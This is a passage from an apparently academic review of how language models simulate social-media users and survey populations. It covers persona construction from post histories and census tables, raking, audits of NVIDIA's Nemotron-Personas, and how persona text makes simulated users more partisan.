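A researcher can also store notes on how someone reacts, a middle way between a profile and raw posts. In *From Memory to Behavior*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a model read the comment sections of six influencers and record triples of situation, feeling and behaviour, such as a hostile comment, anger and a defensive rebuff. When a new comment arrives, the system looks up the most similar situations, along with notes on facts and speaking style. With DeepSeek-V3.2 answering, the average style score for five of the influencers was 42 out of 100 with the simplest prompt, 57 with retrieved raw exchanges and 61 with the notes. The scores for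 how the influencer reacts were 68, 72 and 76 respectively. A model did the scoring using reference notes that the same method had produced, which may have favoured the system. Still, the gap between 42 and 57 suggests that real examples help larger models as well as small ones.

### How much history is enough?

In Schwager and colleagues' fine-tuned model, the overlap in wording between predicted and real replies kept rising with the number of earlier replies, up to the maximum of 29. The only exception was a drop near the end, where few users were left. But 29 short replies are not much text. Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Individual Turing Test*, had over 72,000 private messages from one volunteer's conversations over ten years. Their simulation improved as they added older years, levelled off at about eight years and then got slightly worse, perhaps because the volunteer had changed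 since the oldest messages.

When a program picks the most relevant posts, the best number can be much lower. In *PsyMemBehav*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) retrieved the past posts that shared the most distinctive words with the current discussion, and five posts gave better results than any smaller or larger number they tried. Posts beyond the fifth were mostly repetitive or off topic. For survey answers, more information may not help at all. Suchecki and Florès cite a study in which 500 of a person's earlier answers gave an accuracy of 0.757, compared with 0.765 for demographic facts alone. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) also found that richer personas brought no consistent improvement.

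### When fine-tuning loses the meaning

Fine-tuning brought English replies closer to the real ones in both wording and meaning. In German, the wording improved but the embedding distance hardly changed (from 0.509 to 0.504 for Llama). In Luxembourgish, the distance rose for all three models (from 0.579 to 0.605 for Llama). After fine-tuning, the replies were roughly the right length, whereas one of the models had previously written replies three times too long.

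Schwager and colleagues conclude that the models learned the form of Luxembourgish comments without the content, because they were too weak in the language to begin with. This is dangerous in a simulation, since a researcher who doesn't read Luxembourgish would see only that the output had become tidier. The embedding model might also be weak in Luxembourgish, so they repeated the measurement with one built for the language. For Qwen3, the distance rose with that model too, from 0.415 to 0.470. Training one model on all three languages together did not help. The comparison between languages is rough, because the Luxembourgish comments respond to news articles and may be harder to predict than replies on X.

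### More history can produce a caricature

*Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues, 2025) examines how whole groups of simulated users behave when given real histories. The researchers chose 1,186 people who had discussed the 2024 US presidential election on X and had at least 50 earlier tweets. A classifier labelled each tweet as pro-Republican (+1), pro-Democratic (−1) or neutral (0), and the researchers averaged each person's labels to measure their leaning. They counted anyone above 0.25 as a Republican, anyone below −0.25 as a Democrat, and the rest as neutral.

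Six models from three families (Gemini, Mistral and DeepSeek) then wrote replies of at most 100 characters to the tweets these people had answered. In one condition, the model received only the leaning score. In the other, it received the person's username, biography and 30 of their tweets, but no score. The experiment therefore compares a history with a single number, and provides little evidence about a full written profile.

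With the history, the simulated users were far more loyal to their side. DeepSeek's replies for Republican users were pro-Republican about 45 percent of the time with the score alone and 95 percent with the tweets. But for neutral users, the share of neutral replies fell from 71 to 13 percent. The effect on the whole group is visible in the published counts of replies by side, from which the shares and distances below follow for the larger model in each family:

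| Who wrote the replies | Democratic | Neutral | Republican | Total variation distance from real users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 20% | 48% | 32% | |
| DeepSeek, score only | 15% | 54% | 31% | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek, biography and tweets | 63% | 8% | 29% | 0.43 |
| Mistral, score only | 22% | 57% | 21% | 0.10 |
| Mistral, biography and tweets | 61% | 13% | 26% | 0.41 |
| Gemini, score only | 50% | 30% | 20% | 0.30 |
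| Gemini, biography and tweets | 42% | 36% | 22% | 0.22 |

Given only a score, DeepSeek reproduced the real mix of opinions almost exactly, although it often assigned individual people to the wrong side. Given real tweets, it lost nearly all its neutral replies, whereas Gemini improved slightly. Nudo and colleagues conclude that models caricature right-leaning users more than left-leaning ones, but in these counts almost all the added partisan replies are Democratic.

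Their measure of ideological consistency shows how a simulation can match a person better and still be a caricature. With $C$ for the person's side and $s$ for the side of a reply, each coded as −1, 0 or 1, a reply scores

$$1 - \frac{|C - s|}{2}.$$

Suppose that 30 of a woman's 100 tweets support the Republicans and 70 are neutral. Her average is 0.3, so she counts as a Republican. If partisan tweets then score 1 and neutral ones 0.5, her own tweets average 0.65, while a simulation that writes 95 partisan replies and 5 neutral ones averages 0.975. The simulation gets her side right but greatly exaggerates how often she is partisan. A researcher who chose simulations only by the highest score would therefore prefer it to a faithful one, which would score about 0.65.

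The same thing happened with tone. A widely used classifier rated about 5 percent of the real replies as toxic. Given only the leaning score, the models wrote few toxic replies. Given the tweets, the Gemini family wrote them at a higher rate than the real users did. Nudo and colleagues also ranked each generated reply by toxicity against the 30 tweets in its prompt. Faithful imitations would be spread evenly across the ranks, but most models' replies were more toxic than the user's typical tweet, and many of the Gemini family's were at least as toxic as the worst of the 30. A simulation built from posts can therefore make an occasionally toxic user routinely toxic.

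DeepSeek overused hashtags even without a history. Hashtags appeared in 83 percent of its pro-Democratic replies with the score alone and 71 percent with the tweets, compared with 4 percent of real ones. The tweets increased the share of these replies with emojis from 39 to 66 percent, compared with 13 percent for real users. The history did make the models' vocabulary about as varied as people's.

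Nudo and colleagues blame training, which they think teaches models to favour slogans because slogans predict the surrounding text well, but they did not test this. The choice of tweets may also matter. All 30 came from a collection about the election, so the model never saw the person's posts on other subjects. Nudo and colleagues acknowledge that a general history might have given different results. Leaving out histories wouldn't remove the problem, since the survey-based personas of Michailidis and colleagues also produced extreme partisans.

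### Predicting whom someone answers, and how

Users also choose whom to answer and often react without writing anything. Zhang and colleagues built PsyMemBehav to predict this behavior. It uses data from 5,862 users of Reddit, Bluesky and Twitter, with about 950 recorded actions each. Given a discussion, the system predicts which post or comment the user will respond to, then whether they will comment, like or repost it (quoting counts as reposting), and writes the text of any comment.

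PsyMemBehav gives the answering model both a profile and posts. A model infers 41 traits from the user's earlier behaviour. Of these, 22 are general, such as personality and moral values, and 19 are about online habits, such as how often the person trolls. The prompt also contains the five retrieved posts. The answering model first identifies which traits and posts are relevant to the discussion, then chooses an action.

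The training has two stages. A teacher model sees what the user really did and writes an explanation that connects it to the traits and posts, and the answering model learns to produce the explanation together with the action. This explanation is a plausible story, and nobody knows whether it matches what the user was thinking. In the other stage, a judge compares a complete attempt by the model with one based on the real behaviour, and the model learns to prefer the better one. On users who were not in the training data, the results were:

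| Model | Chose the right target | Chose the right action | Quality of written replies (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B without this training | 47.9% | 56.6% | 44.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.5% | 66.1% | 54.3 |
| PsyMemBehav, from Qwen3.5-27B | 65.3% | 71.4% | 59.7 |

All three received the same traits and posts, so the gain comes from training. In tests on a 9-billion-parameter model, fine-tuning on the real actions without explanations lowered the accuracy of the predicted action from 51.6 to 49.2 percent, while the full method raised it to 59.5 percent.

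The profile helped here even though the prompt also contained posts. Without the general traits, the quality of the smaller model's replies fell from 43.4 to 39.7, and without the online habits it fell to 41.1. In Schwager and colleagues' experiment, a profile barely improved the replies. The difference makes sense because their profile summarised replies that the model could already see, while the 41 traits summarise hundreds of actions that the five posts leave out. A profile is most useful for the part of a history that doesn't fit in the prompt.

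Zhang and colleagues also let simulated users continue real discussions and found that newer models exaggerate too. In one example, 83 percent of the real comments were neutral, compared with 44 percent of GPT-5.4's, 47 percent of Claude Sonnet 4.6's and 70 percent of PsyMemBehav's. Simulated users also replied back and forth too often. Among pairs of real users in which at least one replied to the other, only 4 percent replied in both directions, compared with 12 percent for PsyMemBehav, 18 percent for GPT-5.4 and 44 percent for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

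PsyMemBehav cannot predict when a user will ignore something, because the platforms' records contain comments, likes and reposts but not what the user scrolled past. The system therefore always assumes a reaction. A simulated feed in which every user reacts to every discussion would be much more active than a real one, and a researcher would need another source, such as viewing data, to set how often users don't react.

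### What small models and text metrics leave untested

The clearest evidence for posts over profiles comes from small models. Schwager and colleagues found that the fine-tuned embedding distance improved only from 0.420 to 0.408 across versions of Qwen3 from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Pagan and colleagues found that a 70-billion-parameter Llama sounded no more human than smaller Llama models. But both studies used models from 2025 or earlier, and a stronger model might make better use of a written profile, or keep its replies short without examples. Nobody has repeated the comparison of giving the model nothing, a profile, replies or both on the largest current models.

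Embedding distance also misses errors that any reader would notice. In one published example, a user replied to a complaint about a "woke" sweet that they had never liked it anyway. The model instead told the other person that they were probably a loser, and its distance from the real reply was 0.27. In another, the user offered condolences to someone whose father had died. The model did the same in slightly different words, but its distance was 0.29, worse than for the insult. Averaging over hundreds of replies reduces some of these errors, but not if a model is consistently too rude or too polite.

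A single real reply is also a limited benchmark, since the same person might have replied differently an hour later. Without a second reply from the same user to the same post, no one knows whether 0.397 is close to the lowest possible distance.

People who know the person can judge what these metrics miss. Guo and colleagues asked seven friends of their volunteer and five strangers to rank the volunteer's real answer to a question alongside answers from several simulations. The strangers, who had only a basic profile of the volunteer, preferred one of the simulations to the real answer, while the friends most often put the real answer first. Realism tests with strangers as judges can therefore mislead, because a reply can sound human and still be nothing like the person. Fine-tuning on the volunteer's messages helped most with the tone of everyday chat, retrieving old messages helped most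 with questions about opinions, and the best simulations combined the two. This agrees with the results on X, where examples of someone's writing and facts about their views also helped in different ways.

Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, ran the test in live chats. A friend or colleague of one of the researchers chatted with two anonymous partners, the researcher and a system that used ten years of the researcher's messages. The friends picked the real researcher in 13 of 20 rounds. The system won 7 of 10 rounds when it competed against a human friend imitating the researcher. Neither result differs reliably from a coin toss. If the true rate of recognition were 65 percent, a study would need about 85 rounds to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference from chance.

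## How are personas drawn from census and survey tables?

A simulation of a whole country has to include people who never post on social media, so its personas usually have to start from statistics. The tables the sampling program uses and how it combines them determine whether the simulated population has a realistic number of women like Denise, the invented shop worker from Ohio, or contains implausible people such as 19-year-old widowed judges.

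### Microdata, joint tables and marginals

With microdata, the program can copy whole people. Each row has a weight, the number of people in the population that the respondent stands for, and the program draws rows with probability proportional to weight. Every combination of attributes in the result belongs to at least one real person, so nobody has to know in advance which attributes go together. But microdata are scarce. Statistical offices release records for only a sample of people and often leave out details such as the district. According to *'Truncate, replicate, sample'* (Lovelace and Ballas, 2013), anonymous census records have been available in Britain only since around the turn of the century, and researchers before then had to construct artificial ones. Small samples also produce duplicates. If a survey contains a single widowed farmer under 40, every young widowed farmer in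 the simulation will be a copy of that person.

Published joint tables cover far more people but only a few attributes at a time. The program might draw a combination of age, sex and region from one table, then education from a table by age and sex, then occupation from a table by education. Each step can use only the attributes in its table, so if the occupation table leaves out age, a 23-year-old persona with a law degree is as likely to be a senior judge as a 60-year-old with the same degree.

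With marginals alone, the program can only draw each attribute separately. Impossible people, such as someone who earns $500,000 a year but can't afford health insurance, are easy to find and delete. The more serious error is in the shares of ordinary people. Suppose 40 percent of a population is young and 35 percent has a degree. Independent draws make 14 percent of the population young graduates (0.40 × 0.35) and 21 percent old graduates (0.60 × 0.35). If young people are actually much more likely to have a degree, the simulation has too few young graduates and too many old ones, although no single persona looks strange.

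### Fitting a sample to known totals

Researchers often have a small survey, which shows how attributes occur together, and a census, which gives reliable totals. Statisticians have used *iterative proportional fitting*, also called raking, since 1940 to combine the two. It scales the survey counts to match the census totals for one attribute, then for the next, and repeats the cycle because each adjustment slightly disturbs the previous one.

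Suppose the survey has 100 people. Of the 50 young ones, 30 have a degree, and of the 50 old ones, 10 do. The targets are again 40 percent young and 35 percent with a degree. The program multiplies both young counts by 0.8 to bring the young total to 40, and both old counts by 1.2 to bring the old total to 60. Now 36 people have a degree, one too many, so it multiplies the graduates by 35/36 and everyone else by 65/64. This leaves about 39.6 young people instead of 40, so the program repeats both adjustments.

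| | Young, degree | Young, no degree | Old, degree | Old, no degree | Total young | Total with degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 30 | 20 | 10 | 40 | 50 | 40 |
| Ages scaled | 24 | 16 | 12 | 48 | 40 | 36 |
| Degrees scaled | 23.3 | 16.3 | 11.7 | 48.8 | 39.6 | 35 |
| Ages scaled again | 23.6 | 16.4 | 11.6 | 48.4 | 40 | 35.2 |
| After many rounds | 23.5 | 16.5 | 11.5 | 48.5 | 40 | 35 |
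| Independent draws | 14 | 26 | 21 | 39 | 40 | 35 |

The last two rows have identical totals, but they differ by 9.5 people in each of the four cells, a total variation distance of 0.19. Both would get a perfect score on a check of the marginals.

Fitting preserves the strength of the survey's link between age and education. In the survey, the odds of having a degree are 30 to 20 for the young and 10 to 40 for the old, so they are six times as high for the young. Each fitting step multiplies a whole row or column by one number, which cancels out of this ratio, so the ratio is still six after fitting.

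This is useful only if the survey captures the link between age and education correctly. If a survey recruited its old participants online and therefore found 25 graduates among 50 of them, the ratio would be 1.5. Fitting to the same targets would then give 16.2 young graduates and 18.8 old ones. The totals would still match exactly, so nothing in the fitted table would reveal the mistake. Fitting also can't add a kind of person missing from the survey, because it multiplies the survey's counts and zero times any number is zero.

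Iterative proportional fitting also can't show how attributes are related without data on their joint distribution. Without a survey, the natural starting table has a 1 in every cell, and fitting it to the targets gives 14, 26, 21 and 39, the same result as independent draws. The method needs a sample or an older joint table to do better than drawing each attribute separately, although researchers sometimes recommend it when only marginals exist.

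### Turning weights into whole people

After fitting, each survey respondent has a fractional weight. In the example, a young graduate counts for 0.78 people (23.5/30) and an old person without a degree for 1.21 (48.5/40). Fractional weights are fine for computing an average, but a simulation needs whole people. Rounding the weights in the example would undo the fitting, because all four round to 1, which gives back the original survey with its 50 young people. Lovelace and Ballas point out that with more detailed data, most weights may be below 0.5, so rounding would delete most respondents and leave the population too small.

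Their method, *truncate, replicate, sample*, has three steps:

1. Cut off the decimals. The old respondents in the example keep a 1 and the young ones a 0.
2. Copy each respondent as often as the whole number indicates. This gives 50 old people, so 50 places are still empty.
3. Fill the empty places by a random draw in which respondents with larger decimal remainders have larger chances.

If each respondent's chance of getting a place equals their remainder, then on average 40 of the 50 places go to young people and the population has its intended 40 young and 60 old. Lovelace and Ballas compared this method with four others, including simple rounding, on the same British data and found it the most accurate. Another method avoids fractions by searching for the set of whole respondents that best fits the totals, but it takes much more computing time.

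In *GTA*, Lämmer, Colley and Ebel (2026) used the method to populate a simulated Berlin. Their *Generative Traffic Agents* come from a large national survey, "Mobility in Germany 2017", whose records have weights that correct for the sampling design and for people who didn't respond. The researchers scaled the weights to add up to their target population, then converted them to whole numbers of people by truncating, replicating and sampling. A language model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, wrote a description of each person, planned the person's day and chose a means of transport for each trip. A traffic simulator supplied the travel times.

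The 35,769 simulated people, 1 percent of Berlin's population, made an overall choice of transport close to the survey's. The share of trips on foot was within 0.9 percentage points, the share by public transport was within 2.0, and every category was off by less than 7. To judge these errors, Lämmer and colleagues compared real Berliners with the residents of the other German states. Only Hamburg had a mix of transport closer to Berlin's than the simulation did. For the length and duration of trips, however, the simulation was further from Berlin than the average state was. Trips under half a kilometre made up 2.9 percent of simulated trips, compared with 12 percent of real ones. Simulated pensioners and people without work also cycled far too often.

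The survey supplied both the people and the travel figures used for comparison, so the sampling probably didn't cause these errors. The language model matters more. When Lämmer and colleagues replaced Llama with Qwen2.5-7B, the typical error in the choice of transport rose from 4.1 to 11.9 percentage points.

### Graphical models and Nemotron-Personas

Fitting becomes impractical when personas need many attributes. Two sexes, six age groups and South Korea's 17 provinces make 204 combinations. With about 2,100 occupations as well, there are more than 430,000, and no survey is large enough to fill them. A *probabilistic graphical model* avoids the giant table by stating which attributes directly depend on which others. An invented example for five attributes is

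$$P(\text{all five}) = P(\text{region}) \; P(\text{age, sex} \mid \text{region}) \; P(\text{education} \mid \text{age, sex}) \; P(\text{occupation} \mid \text{education, sex}).$$

Each factor is a table of manageable size, and the program draws a person's attributes from left to right, starting with region. Leaving a connection out of the model means assuming that one attribute doesn't depend directly on another. In the example, occupation doesn't depend directly on age or region, so a woman with a degree has the same chance of being a farmer in the capital as in the countryside.

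The largest public collection of sampled personas, Nemotron-Personas from the chip company NVIDIA, uses such models. NVIDIA's *Designing Nemotron-Personas* describes a pipeline in which a program first draws each person's scores for five personality traits and translates each score into a phrase such as "Generally prefers structure and predictability." A graphical model built from census tables, administrative records and surveys then supplies the demographic attributes. From these and the personality phrases, a language model writes the person's cultural background, skills, goals and hobbies. In a second call, it writes short descriptions of the person as a worker, a patient, a traveller, a cook and so on. Only the demographic attributes come from population tables, and the language model can introduce further distortions when it writes the prose.

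The collection began in June 2025, when NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Personas* (2025) introduced 100,000 American records. By August 2026, NVIDIA listed ten countries: the United States, Japan, India, Singapore, Brazil, France, South Korea, El Salvador, Vietnam and Belgium. The listed totals add up to about 55 million personas, but NVIDIA counts each description separately, and the whole collection has fewer than ten million records. The Korean set, for example, has one million records with seven descriptions each.

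NVIDIA uses the personas to add variety to its models' training data, for example by having a simulated user with a particular job and temperament ask for help. The proportions don't need to be exact for that, but they matter much more to a researcher who wants to treat the personas as a population. *Nemotron Personas Dataset for locale: ko_KR*, NVIDIA's documentation of an extended Korean version, explains that the model includes the separate effects of sex, income, education and field of study on occupation but ignores their combined effects. For Japan, NVIDIA assumes that occupation is independent of education among people of the same sex and prefecture. Taken literally, this means that male doctors in a prefecture have the same mix of education as male cleaners there.

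### How far the Korean personas are from Korea

Two audits compared the one million Korean records with official statistics. Song and Hong (2026), in *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data*, examined the 204 combinations of age, sex and province above. They found a total variation distance of 0.0181 from the national resident register of April 2026, the month the dataset was released. This means that no group defined by these three attributes is over- or under-represented by more than 1.81 percentage points. Song and Hong liken this to the margin of error of a survey with about 2,900 respondents.

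A population with the correct marginals but no links between the three attributes would have a distance of 0.052 from the register. A million people drawn at random from the register's own shares would still have a distance of about 0.005 through chance. The distance for the Korean personas lies between these two values, much closer to 0.005.

The distance changes a great deal with the choice of official statistic:

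| Official statistic | Distance from the Korean personas |
|---|---|
| Resident register, April 2026 | 0.0181 |
| Resident register, January 2025 | 0.0075 |
| Census of November 2024, Korean nationals | 0.0056 |
| Census of November 2024, all residents | 0.0142 |
| Census of November 2025, Korean nationals | 0.0139 |

The register includes Koreans who live abroad and leaves out foreigners. The census counts people where they usually live, and its figures can include or exclude the 1.9 million adult foreign residents. The distance from the 2024 census of nationals is 0.0056, about what chance alone would produce in a million draws. The register's shares shifted by 0.0160 between January 2025 and April 2026, mainly because the country is ageing.

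NVIDIA has not published the dates of the tables it used or how they define the population, so it is unclear which comparison is fair. NVIDIA's *How to Ground a Korean AI Agent in Real Demographics with Synthetic Personas* (2026) comes closest to giving a date, listing the source as "2020–2026 releases" of the national statistics service. The match with the 2024 census suggests that the personas accurately reflect Korea's population in late 2024, though Song and Hong caution that the closest statistic they tried may not be the one NVIDIA used.

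Without a date for the underlying statistics, a user can easily mistake outdated data for a flaw in the pipeline. For example, 15.2 percent of the personas are aged 70 and over, compared with 16.3 percent of people in the register of April 2026. The register of January 2025 also has 15.2 percent, so the shortfall probably comes from old statistics and would grow every year.

Users can correct this part themselves. Song and Hong raked the records to the April 2026 totals for age, sex and province, which reduced the distance from 0.0181 to 0.0073 without changing any record's weight by more than 10 percent. Raking can't remove the rest because it preserves the links between attributes in the data. Giving each of the 204 combinations its own weight removes the distance completely, but requires an official count for every combination and at least one persona in each. That worked here because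 the smallest group had 246 records. With single years of age instead of age groups, 25 of the 2,754 combinations had no personas.

Song and Hong recommend that providers publish the source, date and population definition of their statistics, and that users repeat the check with current figures. The right figures depend on the simulation. A simulated election poll in Korea should match the register, because pollsters there must weight by it, while a study of who uses local buses should include foreign residents.

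### Where the Korean personas go wrong

Age, sex and province are the attributes for which official tables are most detailed, so they are also the easiest to get right. Bae (2026), in *Marginal Alignment Does Not Guarantee Joint-Distribution Fidelity*, examined combinations that involve occupation, field of study and military service, and found much larger errors in the same million records:

| | Korean personas | Official figures |
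|---|---|---|
| Women among managers | 39.5% | 18.8% |
| Women among plant and machine operators | 29.3% | 9.7% |
| Women among clerical workers | 40.9% | 52.8% |
| Education graduates who work in professional jobs | 40.2% | 83.0% |
| Engineering graduates who work in clerical jobs | 44.3% | 19.1% |
| Young men in active military service | 1.1% (ages 19–25) | 26–29% (ages 19–22) |

The personas' attributes are too weakly related to one another. The dataset puts too many women in male-dominated jobs and too few in female-dominated ones, and a persona's field of study is only weakly related to their work. The clearest failure is in military service. South Korean men have to serve in their late teens or twenties, but in the dataset the share of men on active duty hardly changes between ages 19 and 50. A researcher who used it to simulate young men's views on conscription would have almost no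 conscripts.

Some of the official figures are imperfect comparisons. The figures on graduates' jobs come from the 2018 wave of a survey of recent graduates, while the personas cover all adult ages. But the gaps didn't shrink when Bae limited the comparison to personas aged 23 to 26 with a four-year degree. The military rate is an estimate from conscription and population counts. The comparison for sex and occupation depends on how some 2,100 job titles are sorted into nine official groups. Across the sortings Bae tried, the link between sex and occupation was 58 to 73 percent as strong as in the official figures. It was too weak under every sorting, but the results fell on both sides of Bae's 70 percent cut-off.

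NVIDIA's stated assumption doesn't fully explain the results. A model that ignores combined effects could still give men and women the right jobs on average, because sex could still affect occupation on its own. Bae couldn't tell from outside whether the even mix was deliberate or came from the sampling software or the language model, and asked NVIDIA to publish the structure of the graphical model.

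Other combinations passed the audit. First names fit the year of birth, so older women have names that were popular in their youth. The shares for each combination of sex and marital status differ from the official ones by at most 2.9 percentage points. Bae chose these comparisons in advance to check whether the audit could also show a good match, but they are easy tests because NVIDIA probably drew directly from similar tables.

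The problem also appears outside Korea. In the American personas, about half of construction labourers are women instead of about 4 percent, an excess of 46.5 points. The share of men among customer service representatives is 26 points too high. Bae found several large deviations in the Indian and Singaporean sets too, and fewer in the Japanese, Brazilian and French ones. These counts don't rank the sets by quality, because some countries' jobs were available only in broad groups, where errors cancel out. Reducing the Korean comparison from nine job groups to six lowered the number of large deviations from four to two.

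Errors in the personas carry over to any study that relies on them. Bae trained a simple statistical model on the personas to predict a person's type of job from sex, age and education. On other personas from the dataset, the model predicted the mix of jobs almost perfectly, with a total variation distance of 0.001. For 816 employed respondents to a Korean social survey, the distance was 0.159.

Raking can repair some of this if an official joint table exists. With the table of sex by occupation as one of the targets, for example, each female machine operator would count as about a third of a person. The missing conscripts are harder to correct for, because the few soldiers among the young men would each have to count more than ten times, and the simulation would repeat the same few life stories. If military service is central to the study, drawing new personas from better tables is safer.

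### Populations that depend on the topic

A census describes everyone in a country, but a simulated discussion about game development or climate policy needs personas of the people who would take part in it. No statistical office publishes those people's ages and occupations, so *HAG* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to estimate them and arrange the estimates as a tree.

The model picks up to five attributes from a list of twelve and ranks them by how much they matter for the topic. For academic discussions on Bluesky, it chose education, then occupation, country, language and age. It then builds a tree by estimating the share of participants at each education level, the shares of occupations within each level, and so on. Multiplying the shares along a branch gives the share of that kind of person. In a hypothetical example, if 60 percent of participants have a doctorate,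 70 percent of those work at a university and 30 percent of those live in the United States, that branch makes up 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 12.6 percent, or 126 of 1,000 simulated people. This works like a graphical model in which every attribute depends on all the earlier ones, except that the numbers come from a language model instead of a table.

The program fills the branches with matching respondents from the World Values Survey, an international survey of attitudes. If there are too few, a language model invents the rest. In four Bluesky communities that Chen and colleagues checked, 65 to 69 percent of the people came from the survey. Matches become rarer as attributes are added. In one test, the share of real respondents fell from 79 percent with three attributes to 25 percent with nine.

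Chen and colleagues measured the match with the real participants by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and grows as they differ. These are averages over four language models, except for the random draw, which uses none:

| How the population was made | Bluesky discussions | Amazon reviews | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random survey respondents | 0.628 | 0.530 | 0.510 |
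| Language model invents people directly | 0.539 | 0.451 | 0.479 |
| Model estimates each attribute separately | 0.401 | 0.429 | 0.398 |
| Tree | 0.345 | 0.414 | 0.393 |

Most of the improvement comes from asking the model to estimate shares instead of inventing people, and the tree itself adds little outside Bluesky. Chen and colleagues highlight a 37.7 percent reduction in error compared with inventing people directly, but that figure is also for Bluesky alone. The same calculation gives about 14 percent for the Amazon reviews and 11 percent for the film reviews. These scores understate what a tree might achieve, because they compare one attribute at a time and a tree is meant to get the combinations right. Chen and colleagues show combinations in only one picture, of education and income in discussions of scientific research. There, the tree's pattern resembles the reference, while separate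 estimates produce a uniform grid.

The reference is weak because the real participants' ages, jobs and incomes are unknown, and Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o infer them from each person's posts. Sociology doctoral students agreed with 92 percent of a sample of these inferences, but they had only the same posts to judge from. According to the paper, GPT-4o was instructed to answer "Unknown" when the posts gave too little evidence, but the published prompt instructs it to choose the most common option. The prompt also names the community and suggests that its members may have typical characteristics. GPT-4o's assumptions about who discusses game development could therefore enter the reference, and a tree built from another model's similar assumptions would score well even if those assumptions were false.

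Language models also have poor information about some communities. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave badly wrong shares for some Bluesky topics, which Chen and colleagues traced to the model's inaccurate information about them. If researchers can survey even a few hundred real participants, those answers make a better starting table for raking than the model's estimates, which are best kept for topics where no such survey is possible.

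## What distortions enter when a table row becomes a described person?

Even when a persona's opening line comes from a good table, two faults can distort the persona's answers. In *invention*, the model that writes the persona adds details that no data support. If these details lean the same way across thousands of personas, the whole simulated population shifts. In *over-weighting*, the model that answers as the persona gives a fact, such as the person's party, far more influence than it has on real people. Removing invented details does not fix over-weighting, which can occur even when every sentence in the persona is true.

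### The more the model writes, the further left the answers move

Li and colleagues measured invention by letting models write more and more of each persona. They generated about a million personas with six open models and compared four levels of detail. At the lowest level, Denise would have only her census attributes. At the second, a model adds further facts about her. At the third, it also adds subjective attributes, such as her values and political views, and at the highest it describes her freely in prose.

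In simulations of the 2016, 2020 and 2024 presidential elections, the vote moved towards the Democrats as the model wrote more of each persona. At the extreme, free descriptions gave the Democrats every state, although the Republican candidate won at least 25 states in each real election. Yi-34B was an exception to this pattern. A model's own political leaning would affect its answers at all four levels of model-written detail, so the differences between levels must come mostly from the added text.

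For the elections, Li and colleagues could compare the simulations with real votes, and for 500 opinion questions from the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, they had real answers. These comparisons show that the simulations became less accurate. The evidence is weaker for 20 further questions, which had no human answers, so the results show only a trend. A simulation that moves left on these questions could be moving away from the public, or it could have started out too far to the right.

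Li and colleagues also found that the personas' wording became more positive as the model wrote more. A plausible explanation for the political drift is that the writing model fills in missing details by describing warm, community-minded people, whom the answering model associates with liberal opinions. Kang, Moon and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas*, blame the training that turns a raw language model into a polite chat assistant, whose voice they describe as often liberal, professional and cautious.

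Longer descriptions do not always make simulations worse. *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* compared the personality scores of simulated populations with those of real people. Standard prompts produced people who were too positive, which the paper also links to the models' training. Prompts designed to counteract that training brought the scores closer to the real ones, asking for narratives brought them closer still, and characters from human-written literature came closest. The two studies don't directly contradict each other, because one tested votes and the other personality scores. Together they suggest that the content a model tends to write matters more than the length.

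Invented details can also create false links between attributes. *The Personality Trap* (2026) had models write personas with extreme personality traits. When asked for maximum psychoticism, a trait that covers hostility and impulsiveness, several models made far too many of the personas LGBTQ+ or non-binary. Nothing in the input linked the trait to sexuality or gender identity. A simulation built on these personas would falsely associate LGBTQ+ and non-binary people with psychoticism.

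### When a survey answer becomes a standing instruction

In the simulated Twitter of Michailidis and colleagues, invention cannot explain much, because the internal personas restate the answers of real respondents to the 2020 American National Election Studies. The personas nevertheless made the simulated users more partisan than the respondents. To find out which statements were responsible, the researchers removed three layers one after another:

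1. the lists of people and organisations that the person loves or hates
2. the statement of party identity, such as "You are a strong Democrat"
3. the statement of whom the person voted for in 2020.

Even the shortest version kept the person's ideology (for example "slightly liberal"), the problems they considered most important, their demographic facts and their hobbies.

Before entering the platform, each persona filled in a questionnaire that asked it to rate both parties from 0 to 100. The researchers subtracted its rating of the other party from its rating of its own. With the full persona, this gap was 15 points larger than among the real respondents. Removing the love and hate lists brought the gap to the real value, and removing more of the persona pushed it below.

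With the full persona, the simulated users assigned every good trait on the list to their own party and every bad one to the other. All simulated Democrats called Republicans hypocritical, selfish and mean, and the simulated Republicans said the same of Democrats. Removing the love and hate lists, which had driven the ratings, did not change these judgments or whom the simulated users said they would follow. Both changed only when the party statement was removed too.

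The questionnaire came before any interaction, so the platform cannot have caused these differences. But they carried over to the network that the simulated users formed. Michailidis and colleagues measured its segregation with the E-I index,

$$EI = \frac{EL - IL}{EL + IL},$$

where $EL$ is the number of ties between the parties and $IL$ the number within them. The index is −1 if nobody follows anyone from the other party and 0 if ties across and within parties are equally common. With full personas, the network was almost completely segregated. The index rose as partisan statements disappeared, most of all after the removal of both the love and hate lists and the party label.

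In a separate set of runs, the researchers removed the partisan statements only from the biographies shown to other users, and the network hardly changed. What a simulated user is told about itself matters much more than what it learns about others, at least on this platform.

Michailidis and colleagues compared the networks with two studies of real networks. Among about 4,000 US state legislators on Twitter, 21.5 percent of ties crossed party lines, an E-I index of −0.57. Among users who followed politicians during the 2012 election, 33 percent of liberals followed conservatives and 20 percent of conservatives followed liberals. Neither group resembles ordinary users, since the first is made up of politicians and the second probably contains many strong partisans.

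No version of the personas matched every benchmark. The simulated Republicans came close to the real rates of cross-party following once the love and hate lists and the party label were removed from their personas. The simulated Democrats came close only after the statement about their vote was removed too, but by then the ratings of the parties were less polarized than in the survey. In the questionnaire, 46.0 percent of simulated Democrats with the shortest personas would follow someone from the other party, compared with 33 percent of real Democrats. A researcher who checked only one of these numbers could conclude that almost any version was realistic. Michailidis and colleagues therefore recommend deleting statements to measure how much a conclusion depends on them, and advise against using deletion to search for the correct persona.

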